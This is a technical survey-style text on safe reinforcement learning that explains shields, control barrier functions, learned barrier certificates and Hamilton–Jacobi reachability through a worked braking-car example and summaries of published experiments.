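*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute the winning region backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state in which each available action could lead into the set, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The states outside the final set are the winning region.

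For the car, the worst outcome is always the lower cell. The calculation therefore takes the bottom of the present cell, subtracts the distance covered in one second and rounds down to the next multiple of 10 m. It begins at low speed:

- At 5 m/s, full braking stops the car in 2.5 m. From the 10 m cell it stops in the 0 m cell, so it needs 10 m.
- At 10 m/s, a second of braking covers 7.5 m and has to leave 10 m. A gap of 20 m leaves 12.5 m, which rounds down to 10 m.
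- At 15 m/s, a second of braking covers 12.5 m and has to leave 20 m. A gap of 30 m leaves 17.5 m, which rounds down to 10 m and is too little. The car needs 40 m.
- At 20 m/s, a second of braking covers 17.5 m and has to leave 40 m. A gap of 50 m leaves 32.5 m, which rounds down to 30 m, so the car needs 60 m.

The true stopping distance from 20 m/s is 40 m. Holding 20 m/s for a second uses another 20 m, so the exact calculation requires 60 m. The grid requires 80 m.

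| Speed | Gap needed to brake, exact | Gap needed to brake, grid | Gap needed to hold speed, exact | Gap needed to hold speed, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m | 7.5 m | 20 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m | 37.5 m | 60 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | 60 m | 80 m |

The two grid columns are the shield. In general, the shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

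The car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, just inside the winning region, so the shield permits only braking at first. If the policy holds speed whenever the shield allows it, the car brakes for two seconds, holds 10 m/s for one second, then brakes again and stops 10 m short of the obstacle. With the exact figures, the car could have held 20 m/s for the first second and stopped right at the obstacle.

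Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, allowing it would create a risk of a violation that no later action could remove. Holding speed at 60 m is safe for the real car, but the shield blocks it because a crash is possible under the grid abstraction.

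### Finer grids and their cost

Smaller cells reduce both gaps. With 5 m cells, the gap needed to brake from 20 m/s falls to 50 m and the gap needed to hold speed falls to 70 m. With 1 m cells, they fall to 42 m and 62 m.

The excess comes from rounding, which can add up to one cell at every decision. A controller that makes decisions more often on the same grid therefore needs a larger gap. With ten decisions a second, a car braking from 20 m/s covers at most 2 m between decisions, but each time it may be counted as having moved into the next cell. Stopping takes 40 decisions, so with 10 m cells the shield would require a gap of 400 m.

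Making the grid ten times finer in both gap and speed multiplies the number of states by about 100. If the model also tracks a second car's position and speed, the grid has four quantities and the factor is about 10,000. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, so its running time grows at least as fast as the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Some researchers avoid the grid by deriving the permitted actions from a machine-checked proof about continuous motion.

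### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield masks forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. For the car at 60 m and 20 m/s, the preemptive shield offers only "brake", and the post-posed shield changes "hold" to "brake". Later papers call these pre-shields and post-shields.

Pre-shields and post-posed shields keep the car equally safe, but they fit into training differently. Könighofer and colleagues note that PPO and some other common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding simple. Pre-shielding can be difficult with algorithms that lack such a version. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

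When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer can either penalise the policy for proposing the unsafe action or assign that action the reward the safe one received. In the second case, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield always replaces them. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first permitted one, and the learning algorithm can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

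A shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging, provided the replacement rule stays fixed and the policy can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. This is because the environment and the shield together then form an MDP.

### The four experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings on an ordinary desktop computer. They report how long most of the shields took to compute, but show the rewards only as learning curves.

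The first setting has two grid worlds in which a robot visits coloured regions in a fixed order. In the 9 × 9 grid, it must not hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The 15 × 9 grid has a moving opponent instead of bombs. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the smaller grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions kept the unshielded robot from reaching the best score. In the larger grid, the robot found the optimal path only when its shield used a ranked list of three actions and no penalty.

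In the second setting, a simulated car drives clockwise around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

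The third was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out but must not surface early without having picked up a diver. Shielding prevented all violations and made no difference to the score. The policy's only input was the screen, whereas the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three.

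The fourth example was a water tank. Its shield took less than a second to compute. It blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since an open valve can add 6 litres in the three seconds before it may close again. The learners found the same optimal policy with and without the shield, but the shielded versions found it much sooner.

These results show that a shield does not have to slow learning, and that a small shield can supervise a large neural network. They are weaker evidence about practical use, because both grid-world shields used an exact model of the environment and the method's designers chose all the tasks.

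### What the guarantee assumes

If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts this as a win for the system, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on. For example, if worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m. A car that brakes continuously from 60 m away still avoids the obstacle, but only because the coarse grid happened to leave some margin. A finer grid would have left less.

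The shield also needs correct information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of a state labelled "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

For the braking car, the designer has to supply the rule, the strength of the brakes, the grid, and reliable measurements of gap and speed. In return, the car can train without crashing. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that such a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state.

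### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the car's brakes fail to respond in one second out of a thousand. In the safety game, the environment may choose this outcome every time. A moving car then loses from any distance, so the shield has no safe action to allow. If the designer leaves the failure out of the model, the shield works again, but its guarantee is false because the real brakes can still fail.

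A probabilistic shield puts the probabilities back into the model. For each action it computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, assuming that the system takes the safest actions afterwards:

risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of risk_{h−1}(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and an unsafe state has a risk of 1. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. The horizon h is usually finite, because even a tiny risk per step makes an accident almost certain over unlimited time.

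Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery drone that the wind blows off course with a probability of 5 per cent. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow passage between buildings. With a horizon of 20 steps and a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round the buildings and received less reward. With either nonzero threshold, the drone also learned faster and received higher rewards than it did without a shield.

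### Limiting the total risk

A threshold at each step does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the car passes ten junctions and can take each one quickly, with a 1 per cent risk of a crash, or slowly, with no risk. The designer sets the threshold at 1 per cent. The shield permits the quick option at the first junction because the car could take all the others slowly. At the second junction, it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken, and permits the quick option again. A policy that is quick at every junction crashes on 9.6 per cent of drives.

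Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can solve this problem completely. Suppose a coin toss sends the car down one of two roads. Each road offers a safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50 per cent. A policy that crashes on only one road respects the limit, but one that crashes on both does not. On the left road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right, so it must either block a policy that respects the limit or allow one that breaks it. An absolute rule avoids this conflict because it forbids even a policy that crashes on only one road.

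Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the policy takes the worst possible actions on every path it did not follow. This is safe, but in their tests it allowed no more than an absolute shield. Their online shield starts out as strict as an absolute one and records the choices it blocks. After each episode, it adds a recorded choice to the permitted set if the total risk would stay within the limit. If it updated during an episode instead, it could permit the crash on the left in one run and the crash on the right in another, and the policy would crash every time.

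In one test, the limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 20 per cent, and a drone trained only to maximise reward exceeded it, at 24 per cent. A common type of probabilistic shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, allowed every action and left the risk at 24 per cent. An absolute shield removed the risk but allowed only 21 per cent of the drone's choices. The online shield allowed 54 per cent of them at a risk of about 16 per cent. When the limit was 1 per cent, the online shield allowed barely more choices than the absolute shield did.

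The online shield needs every transition probability in the model, which is more than Alshiekh and colleagues required, but it does not need a record of the policy's behaviour in advance.

### Estimating the probabilities

For most machines, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and build the shield for the worst case consistent with the data.

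If the brakes respond in all of 1,000 trials, the observed failure rate is zero, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure probability runs from zero to 0.37 per cent. A robust shield computes the risk using the most dangerous values within the intervals for all the estimated probabilities. Its guarantee holds at the joint confidence level of those intervals.

The robust shield also limits total risk with a budget. Before each step, the policy must specify how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, it can assign all the risk to the left road and none to the right. This gives the shield information that was missing in the impossibility proof, which covers shields that use only the run so far and the proposed action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as the best safe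 policy for the uncertain model, provided the risk equations are solved exactly and some further conditions hold.

They tested the method in two variants of each of three simulated environments, using 10 to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Shields that used simple point estimates often broke the safety limit when there were few samples. The robust shields met it, although in one version of *Pac-Man* the intervals from small samples were too wide to build a shield. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the proof supports the method better than the tests do.

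The method works without knowing the transition probabilities, but it requires a finite abstraction and a simulator that can start from any state. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without that knowledge, no number of successful trials can show that brake failure is impossible.

### Learning the model during training

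A designer needs a good simulator to place the car in any state as often as necessary. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system collects data during ordinary training runs and, in the standard setting, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

The early shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one. If it blocks both, the system never collects the data that would show which untried actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the system ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose at random from all actions. This helps the shield improve, but it means that training no longer has a safety guarantee.

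They ran each configuration 100 times in five small environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations in training as a shield with the true probabilities. It did less well in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. The final policy there was unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes, above the shield's 5 per cent threshold. In many states no action met the threshold, so the shield had to permit the least dangerous ones.

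The length of the look-ahead horizon also mattered. In another task, the system chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. The final policy was unsafe in 40 per cent of episodes when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer, but always safe when it was 100. So a designer has to know roughly how far ahead the danger lies before choosing the horizon.

The adaptive shield needs a finite list of states and a map of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or a simulator that can start from any state. Other researchers train the shield itself from data, without such a map.

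### Relying on a backup controller

Recovery-based shields instead remove the need for a table of all states. For each proposed action, the shield predicts the next state and checks whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety from there. With full braking as the backup, the shield lets the car hold 20 m/s for a second at 60 m, because this leaves exactly the 40 m it needs to stop. The grid-based shield blocked the same action.

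This approach needs a backup controller and a model accurate enough to predict what that controller will do. It can also be overcautious, because it blocks an action whenever the backup controller would fail, even if another controller could keep the system safe. One variant, dynamic model predictive shielding, replaces the fixed backup controller with a planner that also pursues the task.

### Software for building shields

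Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has a well-developed theory but has seen little use in reinforcement learning. They give two reasons. Their own program Tempest, the only tool they know of for building shields in probabilistic environments, ran mainly from the command line, so users had to write code to connect it to their training software. Users also had to model the environment in PRISM, a specialist language for probabilistic models that many of them did not know.

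Their new library, TempestPy, addresses the first obstacle. It works through Gymnasium, the standard Python interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The designer supplies a model file, a safety property and a risk threshold, and a few lines of code then build the shield and attach it to the environment. The designer usually also has to write a function that converts each observation into a model state. For the car, this function would round the measured gap down to the nearest cell.

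A companion library, MiniGridSafe, writes the PRISM model automatically, so no translation function is needed, but it does this only for its own grid worlds. Pranger and Könighofer ran tests in two of these, with five runs per setting. One had a slippery floor next to lava. Systems with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded system kept falling in throughout. In the other, a second robot patrolled the grid, and only the shielded system learned to reach the goal without being caught.

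For any other environment, the designer still has to write the model by hand. Pranger and Könighofer say this can take considerable effort and expertise, especially in deciding which details to leave out. TempestPy also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for a robotics simulator.

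## A control barrier function around a learning controller

Under the grid-based shield, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of at least 60 m, although it can stop in 40 m. A control barrier function (CBF) avoids this extra gap by replacing the table of states with a formula. The function, h, is zero or positive inside a safe region, and the only actions allowed are those that keep h from falling too fast. The designer needs equations of motion and a suitable h.

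### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems that move according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. The term f(x) describes how the state changes without any action, and g(x) describes how strongly the action changes it. For the car, the state is the gap d and the speed v, and the action is the acceleration a. The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1).

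Write ∇h for the slope of h in each direction of the state. The rate of change of h is then

ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u.

The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some permitted action satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Designers usually choose a positive constant times h, which gives ḣ ≥ −αh.

On the boundary of the region, where h = 0, the condition doesn't allow h to fall, so the state can't cross. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as h approaches zero. With a constant α, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If a disturbance pushes the state outside the region, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise again.

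Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, so the safety margin could never shrink. Ames and colleagues call this stronger than necessary. They prove that if at least one controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded region with a regular boundary, then h satisfies the weaker condition for some α.

### The braking car

For the car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance:

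h = d − v²/10.

Its rate of change is −v − va/5. Requiring this to be at least −αh and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ 5αh/v − 5.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20. With α = 0.5 the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and with α = 1 it may hold its speed. At h = 0 the bound on acceleration is −5 m/s², which is full braking. The bound never falls below −5 m/s² inside the region, so the car can always brake hard enough to meet it, which makes h a valid barrier function. Under the older rule, ḣ ≥ 0, a moving car would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was.

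| Gap at 20 m/s | h | Permitted with α = 0.5 | Permitted with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | any acceleration | any acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder | constant speed or braking |
| 50 m | 10 m | braking at 3.75 m/s² or harder | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking | full braking |

The safe region is the same for both values of α. A smaller α makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

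### The quadratic program

The condition becomes a safety filter through action projection. If the policy proposes the action u_π, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh.

The objective is quadratic, and the constraint is linear in u because the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Computers can solve such a quadratic program within each control step.

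With one action and one constraint, the filter doesn't need a solver. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, derive the solution for an object moving towards a wall. The filter compares the proposed action with the bound and takes the safer of the two. For the car with α = 0.5 at 60 m and 20 m/s, the filter replaces a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged.

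The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but here it acts only once a second. With α = 2, the bound on acceleration at 60 m and 20 m/s is +5 m/s², so the filter lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s². One second later the car is travelling at 22 m/s with 39 m left, and it needs 48.4 m to stop.

A discrete-time barrier function prevents this by limiting the value of h at the next decision:

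h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(present state),

with η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the car has to brake at about 2.3 m/s² or harder. Faster decisions are another solution. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove for a simple system that the continuous formula also works in discrete steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. They regard steps of 0.01 seconds or less as typically short enough.

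### A barrier around a learner

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, put a discrete-time barrier function around an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They describe their method, RL-CBF, as the first to combine barrier functions with learning algorithms that use no model, for nonlinear control systems. They assume that the state s changes according to

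next state = f(s) + g(s)a + w(s),

where the designer knows f and g, and w covers whatever the equations leave out, such as friction.

RL-CBF estimates w with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty of the fit at each point. After each step, the system subtracts the model's prediction from the observed state. The Gaussian process uses these differences to compute a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The true w(s) lies within k standard deviations of the mean with a probability that depends on k, about 95 per cent for k = 2.

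The filter uses the end of this interval that is worse for safety. Suppose the road slopes downhill by an unknown amount. Early data suggest that the slope adds 0.4 m/s to the speed every second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With k = 2, the filter uses 0.6 m/s per second. When more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, it uses 0.44 and allows later braking. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so Cheng and colleagues use only the latest batch of about 1,000.

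At each step, the filter computes the smallest correction that satisfies the discrete-time condition under this assumption and stays within the actuator limits. Sometimes no such correction exists, for instance because the brakes are too weak, so the program includes a slack variable ε that relaxes the condition at a very large penalty (Cheng and colleagues suggest a weight of 10¹²). The car then comes as close to meeting the condition as its brakes allow.

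Cheng and colleagues prove that if ε is always zero, the state stays in the safe region with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the interval misses the true w. If ε is sometimes positive but never exceeds ε_max, the guarantee covers a larger region, in which h can fall to −ε_max/η. However, the 95 per cent for k = 2 applies to a single state, so the same confidence over a whole drive requires a larger k.

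Cheng and colleagues also use only affine barrier functions, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. This keeps the discrete-time condition linear in the action, but it excludes the car's function, which contains v². If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, the best single affine function is d − 4v, which requires a distance of 80 m at 20 m/s. Using d − 2v and d − 4v + 20 together reduces this to 60 m.

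### Learning from the corrections

A filter that only corrects actions guides the learning algorithm poorly. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the barrier changes this to braking at 2.5 m/s², a correction of −4.5 m/s². The algorithm then improves the policy around the proposed acceleration, which the car never carried out.

RL-CBF instead adds the earlier corrections to the policy's next proposal, so that learning continues from what the car actually did. Doing this exactly would require storing every past policy and solving a quadratic program for each, so Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to predict the sum of the past corrections. In the example, this network learns to add −4.5 in that state. The combined proposal is then to brake at 2.5 m/s², which the barrier does not need to correct.

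Errors in the second network do not weaken the safety guarantee, because the barrier checks the combined action last. Cheng and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an update can lose when the learner is TRPO, but this performance guarantee need not hold once a network approximates the corrections.

### The pendulum and the line of cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm that can reuse data from earlier policies. The first task was to balance a simulated pendulum. The safe region extended 1 radian (57 degrees) to either side of upright, and the motor's torque could not exceed 15 units in either direction. The barrier's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40 per cent.

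Both algorithms stayed inside the safe region throughout training with the barrier, but left it by a wide margin without it. The barrier versions also came close to the best reward very quickly. The plain algorithms found an equally good controller only sometimes, and more slowly. Under the first policy, the barrier held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the last policy, the barrier's correction had fallen to zero.

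The pendulum test goes beyond what the proof covers. The proof assumes that the designer knows the motor's effect, g(s), exactly and that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state. In the test, the model has the wrong mass and length, so a given torque moves the real pendulum at least about twice as much as the model predicts. The result suggests that the method tolerates some errors outside its assumptions, but it doesn't show how many.

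In the second task, five simulated cars drove in a line through congested traffic, and the algorithm controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured low fuel use and penalised gaps of less than 3 m, while the barrier enforced a minimum of 2 m. The barrier's model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration.

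Neither TRPO nor DDPG violated the 2 m limit when combined with the barrier. Without it, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training, despite the penalty for short gaps. TRPO also learned faster and earned more reward with the barrier. DDPG failed to find a good policy with or without the barrier, but the barrier still kept it safe, so safety did not depend on successful learning.

Cheng and colleagues compared learning with a barrier to learning with no protection. They did not run CPO or a Lagrangian method, so the results don't show how the barrier's reward compares with that of constrained optimisation. Both tasks also have few state variables and simple equations. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) classes the method's safety as probabilistic rather than hard.

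### Removing the filter after training

RL-CBF keeps the barrier in place after training, whereas CBF-RL, a later method by Yang and colleagues, uses it only during training. In a simulator, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term trains the policy to produce actions that need no correction. Yang and colleagues chose this design for humanoid robots, which have noisy sensors and little computing time at each step. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

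The proof in *CBF-RL* applies to filtered motion, so it does not cover the policy when it runs without the filter. The designer still has to write the barrier function by hand and supply a simplified model of how the robot moves.

### The model and the limits of the brakes

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that control-based methods are "usually not plug-and-play" because they need accurate models or hand-crafted functions. They modify a related safety layer, which scales down actions near a constraint, so that it leaves unchanged any action that moves away from the constraint. This speeds up learning, but the safety layer's guarantee also assumes a perfect model and perfect constraints.

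Suppose again that the car's worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of the 5 in the model. The car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the filter acts continuously, and the policy always drives as fast as the filter allows. With α = 1, the filter first commands braking above 4 m/s² after about 1.9 seconds, when the car is travelling at 15 m/s, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. With α = 0.5, it brakes earlier and stops in time, though the proof covers neither case.

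An unexpected event, such as another driver cutting in, can also put the car outside the safe region immediately. Moon and colleagues therefore use two boundaries, a preferred distance and a failsafe distance. Their single constraint acts like a spring that stiffens as the object approaches the failsafe boundary. They prove that the object never crosses this boundary, even after crossing the preferred one, but their motivating examples don't limit how hard it can brake.

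### Finding the function

The function h encodes knowledge that a crash signal does not contain. Cheng and colleagues call it a significant assumption that someone has already supplied a valid safe set, and say that computing one is difficult and takes a lot of computing power.

Ames and colleagues describe one way to construct h for systems with limited actuators. The designer picks a fixed evading manoeuvre, such as rapid braking or swerving, and predicts where it would lead from each state. The value of h is the smallest safety margin along that path. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the gap, so h is the gap left when the car stops, which is again d − v²/10. Most machines have no such formula, so the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the slope of h numerically, which becomes difficult when the state has many dimensions. Backup barrier functions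 build on this construction.

If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial h by sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The designer still has to choose the polynomial terms carefully, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

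### When the action is missing from the first derivative

Using the gap itself as the barrier function, h = d, leaves the quadratic program nothing to adjust, because the gap's rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same problem in a cruise-control example where a car has to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead. A function's relative degree is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears, which is 2 for the gap.

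High-order barrier functions apply the condition repeatedly until the action appears. For the gap, the first step defines a new function,

ψ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v.

Keeping ψ at zero or above means keeping a gap of at least v/α₁. The second step requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, which gives

a ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

Xiao and Belta prove that this keeps the state in the set where both h and ψ are non-negative. This set is therefore smaller than the set of all positive gaps, and it shrinks as the speed rises.

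With α₁ and α₂ both 0.5, the car has to keep a gap of at least 2v. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the upper bound on acceleration is −5 m/s², so the car has to brake fully at once, whereas the barrier function d − v²/10 with α = 1 lets it hold its speed. At 40 m and 20 m/s, which is still inside the protected set, the bound is −10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver, even though the car could still stop by braking fully.

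The simpler starting function saves the designer from deriving the stopping distance, but the formula no longer accounts for the brakes. Xiao and Belta recognise the conflict with actuator limits and propose to manage it by scaling α₁ and α₂, which gives the designer more to tune. For some starting functions, no choice of α₁ and α₂ satisfies the condition. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example where this happens because the action's effect on the second derivative vanishes in some states.

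### Learning the barrier function

Since h is hard to find by hand, many researchers train a neural network to represent it. Guerrier and colleagues describe several sources of training data, including expert demonstrations, distance measurements from a laser scanner and the system's own runs. Other methods start from a cautious hand-written function and learn how far they can enlarge its safe region.

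A network can represent more complicated shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree, and it works with non-polynomial equations of motion. According to Vertovec and colleagues, larger networks can also yield larger control-invariant sets, so the filter interferes less.

However, training only reduces the error on sampled states. Suppose a network gives h = 1 for a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 39 m, where the correct value is −1. The filter then treats the car as safe when it can no longer avoid a crash. The condition also depends on the slope of h, so correct values alone aren't enough. At 20 m/s, the correct h falls by 4 m for each extra m/s of speed. If a network gives the correct value of zero at a gap of 40 m, but its h falls by only 2 m for each extra m/s, the filter requires braking at 10 m/s² and the quadratic program has no solution.

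*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) calls verification of learned barrier functions essential. Guerrier and colleagues say that one method, which trains a barrier network on expert demonstrations, offers only soft constraints. A learned function regains the formal guarantee when someone proves that it is negative in every unsafe state and that, wherever it is not negative, some permitted action satisfies the rate condition.

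Vertovec and colleagues check this by dividing the states into small regions. In each region, they compute straight-line upper and lower bounds on the network, on its slopes and on the equations of motion. If the bounds prove the condition, the region passes. If they prove a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the program splits the region and tries again.

They compared this with dReal, a general solver for formulas about real numbers, on the same trained networks. For two networks with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two other problems, dReal ran out of time. Their method took 25 seconds on one and 145 seconds on the other, which had a larger network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. But for another network with two layers of 64 units, their method needed 36 minutes and more than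 three million regions. The difficulty depends on the equations and the number of state variables as well as network size.

Other researchers make the check part of training. In the usual loop, a program trains a candidate function, searches for a state where the function fails, adds that state to the training data and repeats. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses such a loop as its starting point for barrier certificates, which prove that a system with a fixed policy never reaches an unsafe state. It assumes, among other things, that the equations of motion, the policy and the certificate never change abruptly from one state to the next.

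*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) merges the two stages. It computes the training error over whole sets of states instead of samples, so an error of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The paper reports that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

For the braking car, learning the barrier function could save the designer from deriving the stopping distance, v²/10. The designer would still need to know how strong the brakes are to prove the network safe, because Vertovec and colleagues' method requires bounds on the equations of motion in every region. If the assumed braking strength is wrong, a verified network can fail just as the hand-written formula can.

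## Reachability analysis, backup controllers and Lyapunov functions

To use a barrier function, the designer must first find a valid one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from the system's equations of motion, the safe set and a bound on disturbances. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used the method to protect a real quadrotor while it learned to fly.

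### A game against the worst disturbance

The equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u is the action and d is the disturbance, which covers everything the designer's model leaves out, such as wind. The designer doesn't know the value of d, but chooses a range D(x) that should contain it in each state x.

As in the safety game behind a shield, the calculation treats the unknown part as an opponent. A function l(x) measures how far the state lies inside the safe set and is negative outside it. The outcome of a run is the smallest value that l ever takes, so a single moment outside the safe set makes the outcome negative. The controller picks actions to make the outcome as large as possible, while the disturbance picks values from D(x) to make it as small as possible. The value function is the outcome when both play optimally:

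V(x) = min over d, max over u, of the smallest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance in the range, but if V(x) is negative, some disturbance can force the system out of the safe set whatever the controller does. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest control-invariant set inside the safe set under these disturbances.

For the braking car, l is the gap, now written d. Suppose that slopes and worn brakes can together add up to 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. In the worst case, this leaves 4 m/s² of braking, and the controller's best action is to brake fully. The gap is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/8, which is 10 at 60 m and 20 m/s. Without any disturbance, V would be d − v²/10, the same as the barrier function of the previous section, which gives 20.

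Most systems have no such formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states. It starts with V = l and works backwards in time. At each grid point it finds the action that does best against the worst disturbance, and lowers V if the disturbance can still push the system towards a smaller value. It repeats this until the values in the safe region settle.

### Handing over at the boundary

Once V is available, the learned policy can take any action while V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, a safe controller takes over and chooses the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. A car at 20 m/s could drive freely until the gap fell to 50 m, then brake fully. The barrier filter in the previous section instead slows the car gradually as it approaches the boundary.

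Fisac and colleagues note that moving the proposed action to the nearest safe one would be enough at the boundary. They use the safest action instead because it gains the most safety margin, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

They also prove that it is enough for D(x) to contain the true disturbance at every state where V equals some single level between zero and its present value, even if D(x) is wrong elsewhere. Suppose oil covers the last 4 m before the obstacle, and the model omits it. Wherever V equals 5, the gap is at least 5 m, so the model is right in those states. A safe controller that takes over at V = 5 keeps the car off the oil, whereas one that waits until V = 0 may need those last 4 m to stop.

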